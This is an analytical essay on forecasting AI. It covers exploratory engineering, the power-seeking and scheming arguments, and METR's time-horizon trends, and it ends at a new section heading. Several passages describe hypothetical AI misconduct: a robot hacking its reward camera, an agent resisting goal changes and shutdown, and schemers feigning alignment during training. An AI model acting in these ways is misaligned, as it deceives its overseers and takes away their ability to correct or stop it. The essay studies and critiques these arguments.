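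In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler analysed machines made by placing individual atoms or molecules. He could not test his designs, so he adopted rules for rejecting them. Phoenix quotes the main ones in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*. Drexler rejected any device that would break the second law of thermodynamics or need a material stronger than those that accepted physical models describe. *Theoretical Applied Science* adds that the designs should be simple, leave generous safety margins and use only mature science. That excludes wormholes, because the physics is too new, and a breakthrough in long-range weather forecasting, because someone would first have to discover a theory that works.

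These rules make the conclusions modest. If a design works on paper with ordinary materials and a wide margin, engineers with better materials should be able to do at least as well. Drexler described his aim as finding lower bounds on performance, which don't limit how well a system could perform or predict what people will build.

Another reason to take such arguments seriously is that designers need only one option to work. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle's book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* repeats an example of Drexler's, a machine with five essential parts (a motor, a power supply, a vacuum pump, a pressure sensor and a gas-tight wall) and ten plausible ways of making each. Suppose each option has an even chance of working. A single complete design then has a chance of only 0.5⁵, about 3 per cent. But the chance that all ten options fail for a given part is 0.5¹⁰, about 0.1 per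 cent, so the chance that some combination works is

(1 − 0.5¹⁰)⁵ ≈ 99.5 per cent

Each added option raises the odds that at least one will work, whereas each added step in a chain of argument lowers the odds that the conclusion holds. But the calculation assumes that the options fail independently. If there is a 20 per cent chance of a common problem that defeats all of them, the probability that at least one works falls to about 80 per cent, and adding more options of the same type won't raise it much.

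### Idealised agents

Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, proposed extending the method to AI. Safety engineers mostly relied on testing and on formal proofs about particular programs, both of which require an existing system. Muehlhauser and Hibbard wanted to predict the behaviour of broad classes of future agents from their mathematical structure. They cited successes of exploratory engineering in other fields, such as Israeli scientists printing the Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead in 2007.

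Their main example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI receives observations and a numerical reward from its environment. It considers every computable way the world might be, gives simpler possibilities more weight at the start, and adjusts the weights as observations come in. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward:

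expected reward of an action = Σ (probability of world w) × (total future reward in w after that action)

No computer could run AIXI exactly, because AIXI considers infinitely many worlds. Muehlhauser and Hibbard therefore used finite versions, and the results they describe do not depend on infinite computing power.

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau asked what such agents would do if they could alter their own inputs, and found that several types would take direct control of the reward signal. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats neglected food to press a lever that stimulated the reward circuits in their brains.

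In an invented example of this reasoning, a cleaning robot gets a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, depending on how clean the room looks to a camera, and it plans 100 steps ahead. Honest cleaning earns 0.8 per step, or 80 in total. The robot could instead spend five steps, without reward, getting into the camera's software, and then give itself 1 per step for the remaining 95. If it believes that this will succeed with probability p, and that failure would leave it with nothing, tampering has an expected reward of 95p. It will tamper if 95p is greater than 80, or p is above about 84 per cent. If it plans 1,000 steps ahead, the threshold falls to about 80 per cent. Raising the reward for honest cleaning to 0.99 per step would make cleaning better than even certain success at tampering over 100 steps (99 against 95), but not over 1,000 (990 against 995).

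The robot reaches this result by maximising what its designers told it to maximise, which requires neither malice nor a faulty program. Daniel Dewey drew the related conclusion that an agent dependent on rewards from human users would try to replace those users with a mechanism that gives rewards more reliably.

But a small change to the objective reverses the prediction. Ring and Orseau found that some agents would resist wireheading, and in 2012 Hibbard described conditions under which an agent would avoid it. The agent needs some prior knowledge of its environment, and its designers have to define its goal as a function of its internal model of the world instead of the reward it receives. A robot built this way would clean the room instead of hacking the camera, because it would predict that hacking leaves the room dirty and so does nothing to achieve its goal.

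Muehlhauser and Hibbard acknowledge that they are stretching Drexler's definition. The stretch is large, because no law requires future AI systems to maximise a reward signal in the way that the laws of motion constrain every rocket. The wireheading result is a conditional forecast that a system will tamper with its reward signal if it maximises that signal, plans far enough ahead and can tamper easily. Reinforcement learning does not automatically produce such a system. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward is a signal that a training program uses to adjust a network, and that the trained network may never represent it or aim for it.

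The work can still be useful. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson used theoretical models to identify the "confinement problem", which is how to stop a program from leaking the data it works on. This gave security researchers something definite to work on, and Hibbard's alternative objective could do the same for researchers studying wireheading. The work identifies a way for a system to fail and a possible remedy, but it doesn't show how often either will matter.

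### A design with no path to it

A critic can accept every calculation in an exploratory design and still ask how anyone would build it. The physicist Richard Jones made this objection to Drexler in Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*. He found no obvious errors or violations of physical law in *Nanosystems*, and he agreed that molecular-scale machines are possible, because living cells are full of them. But he thought that many vital components in Drexler's designs were "black boxes", and that supporters seriously underestimated the trouble that sticky surfaces and the random jostling of molecules would cause. He also saw a huge gap between existing technology and the proposed machines, and supporters could not agree on how to cross it.

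Phoenix replies that scientists should either find a specific error or say that they don't know. He has a point about critics who dismiss a design without reading it. But a missing component is also a specific problem, and a critic who identifies one need not prove that nobody can ever supply it.

A better reply distinguishes two meanings of "buildable", as *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* does. In the broad sense, a design is buildable if it breaks no known law and someone with the right tools could make it. In the narrow sense, it must also be achievable with foreseeable extensions of current technology. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian pioneer of spaceflight theory, showed only that rockets were buildable in the broad sense. According to Fourmilab, by 1903 he had shown that a multistage rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit, though he had no idea how to build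 the engines, fuel tanks or guidance systems. If people had waited to study rockets until someone could build the parts, they might have taken longer to learn which parts they needed.

People remember Tsiolkovsky's rocket and the turbojet because they worked. Drexler's own proposal is less encouraging. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) found that the mathematics held up well enough to be interesting, but that researchers had published only a handful of relevant experiments in more than thirty years. In one, from 2003, Japanese scientists picked up and put down single silicon atoms on a very cold surface. That supports the claim that the basic operation is possible, but it falls far short of demonstrating a factory.

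Robin Hanson admires *Nanosystems* and accepts that the technology it describes is possible, but he objects to what Drexler inferred about how fast it would develop. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, he points out that the physics is compatible with steady progress over a few more centuries or much slower progress over millennia. Hanson guessed that the first 27 years had covered 10 to 30 per cent of the distance. Drexler expected a sudden transformation, but his calculations gave no reason for one. The same gap exists in AI when someone infers that a machine will soon do something from the fact that a machine could do it.

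Learning what is possible can make the future harder to predict. An online book chapter from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, says that exploratory engineering can reveal so many possibilities that people feel they know less than before.

### Omohundro's argument

Steve Omohundro wanted theory to deliver more than possibilities. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in conference proceedings in 2008, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One of his examples is a very intelligent chess computer whose only goal is to play well. The argument builds up as follows:

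1. **Self-improvement.** The computer would win more games if it were a better player, so it has a reason to study its own workings and improve them.
2. **Clear goals.** A system that rewrites itself has to know what counts as an improvement. In a talk on his website, Self-Aware Systems (2009), Omohundro imagines that the program also has to play checkers and must decide how much each game matters. A utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, settles such conflicts.
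3. **Rational choice.** The system will try to act so as to get the highest expected utility, because inconsistent choices waste resources.
4. **Protection of the goal.** If someone rewrote the utility function to favour losing, the computer would lose games in future. By its current function that is a bad outcome, so it will resist the change.
5. **Self-protection.** A computer that someone has switched off wins no games.
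6. **Resources.** More computing power would help it play better, and money would buy computing power.

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. The thesis explains why a system with a harmless-sounding goal could still do harm. Most of the steps in the chess example also work for goals such as proving theorems or making paperclips.

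The step to rational choice relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. An agent that violates the conditions can lose money and gain nothing. For example, an agent might prefer chess to checkers, checkers to Go, and Go to chess, and be willing to pay a dollar for each switch to a game it prefers. A trader can sell it three switches that return it to its original game with three dollars less. Omohundro inferred that a self-improving system would remove such inconsistencies.

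Omohundro also argued that almost all systems would protect their utility measurements from corruption, whereas Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent corrupts the measurement. Both conclusions can be correct because they concern different agents. A chess computer whose goal is to win games has a reason to keep its scoring accurate, while one whose goal is a high number on its scoreboard has a reason to change the scoreboard. Someone who knows only that a future system will be intelligent and pursue a goal can't tell which of these it will do.

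### What could happen and what very likely would

Armstrong and colleagues split Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that a generic AI design could end up with these drives. They consider this nearly certain, because each step makes the chess computer better at its original task and so fits its original programming. The strong claim is that such a design very likely would end up with them. They found that the argument for this claim needs several assumptions that Omohundro had not stated or defended.

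If an AI could have any motive that a human can have, humans are a test of the thesis, and they don't fit it well. Many people make little effort to become more rational, and some give up promising careers. Omohundro cited people who want to improve themselves as evidence for his view, so people who don't should count against it. The strong claim holds only if typical advanced AIs would have different motives from a large part of humanity, or if ordinary humans would acquire the drives on becoming superintelligent. Either might be true, but the paper offers no real evidence for either.

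Another assumption is that the benefits of becoming fully rational outweigh the drawbacks. The theorem shows that an agent with inconsistent preferences can be exploited, not that anyone will exploit it much. People fall for extended warranties, but they don't usually keep paying for a series of trades that returns them to where they started. Adopting a utility function is also risky, because a maximiser will sacrifice anything the function leaves out for a tiny gain in what it includes. An agent that doesn't fully understand its own values might reasonably decide not to express them as a utility function. Competition would strengthen the pressure to become rational, though agreements among agents might weaken it.

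The strong claim also assumes that we can learn something about a system's behaviour from the fact that it maximises a utility function. But any sequence of actions maximises some utility function, such as one that gives that exact sequence the highest value. A robot that switches itself off on request maximises a utility function that values switching off on request. To predict dangerous behaviour, the argument also needs to assume that realistic AIs will have fairly simple goals and pursue them hard enough to sacrifice everything else. Armstrong and colleagues thought simple goals plausible for AI because human morality would be hard to encode. That assumption looks weaker for language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing and may pick up complicated values, or at least complicated habits.

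Armstrong and colleagues suggest a more limited use for the argument. Economists use supply and demand curves to describe simplified buyers and sellers, then ask how real ones differ. Omohundro's rational agent could serve as a similar baseline. A designer who thinks a particular system won't resist being switched off can use it to explain which step of the argument fails and why. This seems the best use of the argument, since developers can treat it as a list of things to check for without claiming to know how often they will find them.

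Defenders of the argument also count it slightly in its favour that critics had often proposed easy solutions to the danger, some in question sessions at conferences, and that these had always turned out to have flaws. This is weak support, because flawed solutions show that the problem is harder than the critics thought but do not make the behaviour likely.

### The power-seeking theorem

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues tried to express claims about "most" goals mathematically. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives a reward that depends on the state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible total reward.

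In a small decision tree, an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to the single outcome Off, or stay on and choose among outcomes A, B and C. It remains permanently in whichever outcome it reaches, and it maximizes long-run reward. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 10 to the four outcomes. The optimal policy is to be switched off in the six assignments that give Off the 10, and to stay on in the other 18. Staying on is therefore optimal for 75 per cent of the assignments, although nobody gave the agent a preference for survival.

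Turner and colleagues measure a state's power, roughly, by how well an optimal agent could do from there on average across many possible reward functions. If each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, Off is worth 0.5 on average. An agent that stays on can choose the best of three outcomes, which is worth 0.75 on average, so it has more power by this measure because it has more options.

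The theorem extends the example to larger environments. Suppose one action leaves open a set of long-run outcomes that contains a copy of everything another action leaves open, and more. Any probability distribution over reward functions has variants, produced by swapping the rewards between states in every possible way. If the agent cares enough about the distant future, at least as many of these variants favour the action with more options as favour the other, which is what "tend to" means in the paper's title.

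The proof also assumes that the agent is perfectly optimal and can see the full state of a finite environment. Turner and Tadepalli relaxed the optimality requirement in 2022, showing that similar results hold for many other decision procedures whose targets depend on an adjustable parameter. But neither result specifies which reward function or parameter a real system will have. Developers don't choose rewards at random. If they want a system that accepts being switched off, they will look for one of the six assignments in the tree that produce this behavior, and finding one would not contradict the theorem.

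How one counts outcomes matters too:

| Outcomes after switching off | Outcomes after staying on | Share of reward assignments that favour staying on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 75% |
| 1 | 99 | 99% |
| 100 | 101 | about 50.2% |
| 3 | 1 | 25% |

Off need not be a single outcome, because the world continues after the agent is switched off and the agent might care how. If it could arrange its affairs in 100 different ways before someone switches it off, and its goals distinguish between them, its preference for staying on could nearly vanish. Which row describes a real system depends on its choices and on what its goals distinguish, which the mathematics alone does not determine.

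The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test instrumental convergence in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He imagined an agent with randomly chosen basic desires and asked which choices it would favour. He found some bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, or give it more options later, which is in the same direction as Turner's result. He found no such general bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, including acquiring resources. Gallow concluded that these biases give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

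The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the leading theorems of this type do not support the conclusions people draw from them. A central difficulty is that the theorems use "power" in a technical sense, in which an agent gains power by keeping three options open instead of one. Permanently taking control from humanity is far more extreme, and an agent would need both the ability and a reason to go that far. A defender can answer that controlling everything would leave even more options open, but this answer depends on a model in which the agent can take control without losing or risking too much, and a small decision tree does not provide one.

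In a 1959 talk, Feynman called for electron microscopes a hundred times better, though he knew of proofs that a certain type of lens could not be improved further. The proofs assumed that the lens had a symmetrical, unchanging field, and he asked why the field had to be symmetrical. In the 1990s researchers sharpened electron microscopes by adding lenses without that symmetry, and the proofs still held for symmetrical lenses. A developer who wants an AI system that doesn't seek power can likewise look for assumptions in the theorems about power-seeking that the system doesn't have to meet.

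### Counting schemers

A related argument concerns scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims during training in order to gain power later. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about AI risk, examined the reasons for expecting this in *Scheming AIs* (2023). One of them is a counting argument:

1. A system that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to do well in training. It might want what its developers want, for example, or want to earn rewards.
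2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. Whether it wants paperclips or prime numbers, it has a reason to perform well now, so that its developers keep it as it is and deploy it.
3. Many more possible schemers than non-schemers therefore do well in training.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Instead of relying on the strict version, Carlsmith put more weight on one he called "hazy": there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial probability unless there is some reason to think that training avoids them. He estimated the chance at about 25 per cent if developers used standard methods to train goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to scheme.

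Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that an argument of the same form would prove that neural networks never work. Suppose developers train a network to tell cats from dogs and hold back 20 pictures to test it. There are 2²⁰ (about a million) ways to label those 20 pictures, all compatible with a perfect score on the training pictures, but only one labels every test picture correctly. If every labelling were equally likely, the network would average 50 per cent on the test. Real networks do far better, so something about training must favour a tiny minority of the possible labellings.

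A count becomes a probability only when one adds a measure, which states how likely training is to produce each system:

P(schemer) = Σ (probability that training produces system i), over all schemers i

The probability that training produces a schemer equals schemers' share of the possible systems that do well in training only if those systems are all equally likely. Suppose there are 990 schemers and 10 non-schemers among them. If all 1,000 are equally likely, the probability of a schemer is 99 per cent. If training is 200 times as likely to produce any given non-schemer as any given schemer, the probability is 990 / (990 + 2,000), or about 33 per cent. If it is 10,000 times as likely, the probability is about 1 per cent.

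Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, answered that Belrose and Pope had counted functions, meaning possible patterns of inputs and outputs, when a careful counting argument concerns the settings of a network's parameters. Many settings can produce the same function, and simple functions tend to have more of them, which may help explain why networks recognise new cats. On this view, a counting argument can work. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because nobody has shown that schemers take up more of the space of parameters than honest systems do. Carlsmith considered two possibilities. A simple goal combined with a talent for deception might take little to encode. But a schemer also has to keep working out when and how to pretend, and training might favour a system that skips this extra work.

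Belrose and Pope are right that the raw count shows nothing about what training will produce, but their title goes a bit further than their argument. If training selects only for good behaviour in training, and schemers behave well there, then assigning scheming a low probability also needs a reason. The success of image classifiers shows that training favours some possibilities over others, but not whether it favours honest motives. People will have to study that by training systems and looking at the results.

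### Premises that 81 papers leave out

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for unstated assumptions in the academic literature on existential risk from AI. In September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science and found 233 entries. They removed duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria, which left 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three authors read each one.

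Many of the papers defined AI by comparing it with humans, often through games and benchmarks, and inferred general ability from success at particular tasks. Many linked the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or a similar inner state, and tended to assume that a machine would acquire such a state rather than show how it might. The papers often switched from AI to AGI without defining AGI clearly. Almost none discussed the material and political conditions that AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and the interests of large companies.

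Bareis and colleagues found exceptions, including a paper in which Thorstad argues that predictions of an intelligence explosion leave out hardware limits and falling research productivity. In another, Leggett compares uncontrolled AI with an economic system that already pursues a single goal, a return on capital.

The review gives more support to a complaint about how people argue than to the conclusion that the feared outcomes are implausible, because an omitted premise may still be true. Some of the omissions also don't affect the main theoretical arguments. Omohundro's chess computer, for example, doesn't need to be conscious to seek more computing power. The review mostly reports its findings in phrases such as "many papers" and "a considerable proportion", without counts, so readers can't tell how common each fault is. It also acknowledges that it excludes the blogs, books and reports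 where much of the debate takes place.

The missing material conditions still matter for the theory, because a calculation that treats all goals alike leaves out the companies that choose which systems to train and keep. A company that loses customers when its agents refuse to stop has a reason to train them to stop. If it also gains customers when its agents finish long jobs without help, it may end up rewarding them for continuing even when told to stop.

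## The view that measured trends are the best guide

Forecasters can also measure existing systems and extend the trend, without assuming how future systems will be designed. Nobody in 1975 could have drawn the circuits of a 2005 processor, but the trend in transistor counts gave a rough guide to its size. Processors of the mid-1970s had roughly 5,000 transistors, and doubling that every two years for thirty years gives about 160 million. Intel's Pentium D of 2005 had 230 million. Armstrong and colleagues concluded from their case studies that models predict better than a person's judgement does, and a fitted trend is one of the simplest models. It is also easy to correct, because forecasters can check each new measurement against it.

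### Computing power and scaling laws

The growth of the computing power that developers use to train models is one of the steadiest trends in AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, lists this growth among the inputs that are useful for prediction, because it follows from the economics of hardware. More computing power has usually meant better AI. The computer scientist Rich Sutton called this the "bitter lesson" of seventy years of research. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods that used more computation eventually beat programs built on researchers' own knowledge of the task.

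Scaling laws put numbers on this. Researchers test a trained network on data they held back from training and calculate its loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the truth. As Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, explain, the loss falls as a power law:

loss = a × Cᵏ

C is the computation spent on training, which depends on the number of parameters and the amount of data. Researchers fit the constants a and k to their measurements, and k is negative. In early work on vision, language and audio, k varied between −0.07 and −0.35. The exponent makes a great difference to the cost of progress:

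| Exponent k | Fall in loss from 10 times the computation | Computation needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.07 | 15% | about 20,000 times as much |
| −0.10 | 21% | about 1,000 times as much |
| −0.35 | 55% | about 7 times as much |

Later versions of the formula add a constant for the loss that no amount of training can remove, since nobody can predict every next word of a text. In these versions, the gains shrink as the loss approaches that constant.

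Developers train small models, fit scaling laws to the results, and use them to choose the size and amount of training data for a far more expensive model. These laws have held for language models from a few billion parameters to hundreds of billions, which is an impressive record for an extrapolation. But they predict only the loss, which few people outside a laboratory care about.

### METR's time horizons

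METR's measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, is easier to interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines it as how long humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The AI is usually several times faster than a human, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works for two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

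P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where h is the 50 per cent horizon and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is the length at which the same curve gives 80 per cent.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time has little to do with reliability. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 16 hours at 50 per cent success, but only 3 hours 6 minutes at 80 per cent. Extending the curve through those two points gives a 99 per cent horizon of about four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, but it finds that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons grow at very similar rates. Marcus's objection therefore applies more to what a horizon means than to how fast it grows.

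The curve also doesn't show differences between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues' data showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024. It also applies the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and finds similar exponential growth. The trend is therefore not limited to programming, though the length of the horizon varies greatly between kinds of task.

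In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the doubling times, in days:

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

When METR changed the tasks it uses to estimate time horizons, it reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. The change lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, which made recent progress look faster. The doubling time therefore depends on the choice of tasks and, even more, on the trend line's starting year.

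### From one and a half hours to eight

When the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest published 80 per cent horizon was 1.5 hours. To estimate when it would reach eight hours, a full working day, one first counts the doublings:

log₂(8 / 1.5) ≈ 2.4

The date then depends on the doubling time:

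| Doubling time | Wait from 20 April 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 17 months | September 2027 |
| 131 days | about 10.5 months | March 2027 |
| 4 months | about 10 months | February 2027 |
| 89 days | about 7 months | November 2026 |

These doubling times all come from METR's work, and the dates they imply span ten months, which is still a narrow range for AI forecasting. The median specialist in the survey gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030.

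On 8 May METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. A forecast starting from 1.5 hours would not have reached that horizon until late November with a seven-month doubling time, or late August with a four-month one. Restarting from the new figure leaves 1.4 doublings to reach eight hours, which moves the seven-month forecast for that milestone from September 2027 to February 2027 and the four-month forecast to October 2026.

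A forecast that starts from the latest record can easily be skewed by whatever was unusual about the model that set it. Publication dates can also mislead. METR needs at least a week or two to evaluate a model and sometimes takes much longer to publish, so two records can be published close together even though the models were released further apart. Fitting one line to the results of many models, plotted by release date, avoids most of these problems.

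In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes a more careful forecast that also looked too low within weeks. In January 2026 the best 50 per cent horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up. Claude Opus 4.6 then came out, two and a half months after the previous leader, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Taken at face value, that is a doubling every two months, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which allows for anything from almost no progress to nearly four doublings. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell from this whether the acceleration was real.

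Measurement error affects the slope of the trend much less than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its revised collection, and estimated the rest. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying every horizon by the same number leaves the doubling time unchanged but still changes the forecast. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at seven months per doubling, the forecast date for an eight-hour horizon would move by more than eight months. The slope would also be wrong if stronger programmers had worked on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could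 not test without more data from METR.

### Whether the trend would have held in a different history

A good fit to past data doesn't explain why a pattern should continue. Armstrong and colleagues check a pattern by asking whether it would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. This check favours Moore's law over Hanson's series of past leaps, whose dates could easily have been different.

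The same check casts doubt on the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "Law of Time and Chaos", which puts the evolution of life, the development of technology and the growth of computing into one accelerating series. If the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs had missed, the biological part of the series would look different, but it is hard to see why that should affect how fast engineers improve computers. The older points therefore add little support to Kurzweil's forecasts. The forecasts could still be right, because Moore's law is one of their main inputs and holds up on its own.

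A trend that fails the check may depend on a hidden condition rather than being false. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that Moore's law may need a free market, since Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones. METR's trend probably depends on more conditions. If ChatGPT had flopped in 2022, investors would have spent less on training, and horizons would presumably have grown more slowly. A forecaster who extends the trend is predicting only that horizons will keep doubling if spending and research keep growing as they have.

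The chart may help to sustain the trend it shows. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in hopes of keeping its line going up. Moore's law worked similarly once chip-makers began to plan around it. This makes a trend more dependable while people believe in it, and perhaps more fragile if they stop.

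The causes behind a trend can also change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason, and it attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. Outsiders cannot easily check the evidence, because Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR had found most informative, and METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. If METR is right, a trend line fitted to the years when people did nearly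 all of the research will be too low from now on, and nobody has a long record of the new process to fit a new line to.

### Sustained effort and new ideas

Armstrong and colleagues also ask whether a goal needs only "grind" (hard work and resources) or also "insight" (ideas that nobody can produce on demand). They think people can predict grind quite well. Their extreme example of this predictability is Moore's law, because the efforts of many engineers in many fields average out to steady growth. Someone who predicts AI from the growth of computing power usually assumes that grind is enough.

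Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In 2014 they asked how anyone would predict the date of its proof, and suggested that if building AI was comparably difficult, forecasts of when it would be built should have much wider error bars. A proof produced with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026.

Armstrong and colleagues were right that the date was unpredictable, since no trend available in 2014 pointed to it. But the case weakens their distinction between grind and insight. Years of spending on chips, data and training produced systems that could contribute to a problem that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve. So even if a goal needs new ideas, more computing power may help to reach it.

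Averages are also easier to predict than individual cases. Suppose there are 100 open problems, each with a 5 per cent chance of being solved in any year, independently of the others. About five will be solved in the first year, and the number will seldom be lower than one or higher than nine. But any particular problem has about a 10 per cent chance of being solved within two years and about a 10 per cent chance of taking more than 45. Trends are therefore a better guide to how many problems of some kind AI will solve than to whether it will solve a given one. Similarly, they are a better guide to the date of human-level AI if it depends on many small improvements than if it depends on a single missing idea.

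### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A forecaster who knows next year's loss still has to work out what a model with that loss can do. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to "emergent" abilities, which large models have but small ones lack, and which extrapolating from the small models' performance would not predict. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

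In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed that some of these jumps depend on how one keeps score. A sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. Suppose, as a simplification, that every answer has four digits and the model gets each one right with the same probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p⁴, and we can work backwards from the reported scores:

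| Parameters | Whole answers correct | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 32% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 53% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 95% |

Accuracy on whole answers rose by about 6 percentage points per doubling in size between the two smaller models, and by about 19 between the two larger ones. Gains in accuracy per digit shrank instead, from 19 points per doubling to 11. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar effect in real data. When they gave GPT models credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the sudden improvement disappeared, and they could create apparent jumps in image-recognition systems by choosing a strict enough measure.

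The surprise is still real for someone who needs correct sums, since an answer with three of four digits correct is useless to them. This suggests that forecasters should extend a smooth measure and then convert the result into the outcome they care about. They would have to choose the measure beforehand, and the conversion can still go wrong. A straight line through the per-digit accuracy of the two smaller models passes 100 per cent at around 70 billion parameters, which is too optimistic.

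Later work has not settled how many jumps are of this kind. Krakauer and colleagues report that other studies question how far the 2023 finding generalises, and that some researchers attribute the new abilities to larger models' greater skill at using examples in a prompt. Krakauer and colleagues themselves would call an ability emergent only if a network had reorganised itself internally so that a compact description predicted what it did, much as fluid dynamics describes water by its pressure and flow without tracking each molecule. By this definition, a jump in test scores is neither necessary nor sufficient. A compact description of this kind could be more useful to forecasters than a curve of scores, because it might also hold on untested tasks, but researchers rarely have one.

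Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish two hypotheses that people often treat as one. The weak scaling hypothesis is that loss falls as a power law of computation. They consider it uninteresting on its own, but an experiment could refute it, for instance by showing that loss stops falling as developers use more computation. The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls. They find this one interesting but untestable until someone names the abilities in advance, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or at what loss.

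The losses OpenAI published for its models in 2026 illustrate the gap between loss and capability. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, on the blog thezvi, that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss after their first stage of training, although they came out almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training, which this loss does not measure. The post also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

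METR's trend fills part of this gap because it can be used to make falsifiable forecasts about ability, such as "The 80 per cent horizon on these tasks will reach eight hours by September 2027." But such a forecast doesn't identify which eight-hour tasks a model will be able to complete.

### Saturation, contamination and cheating

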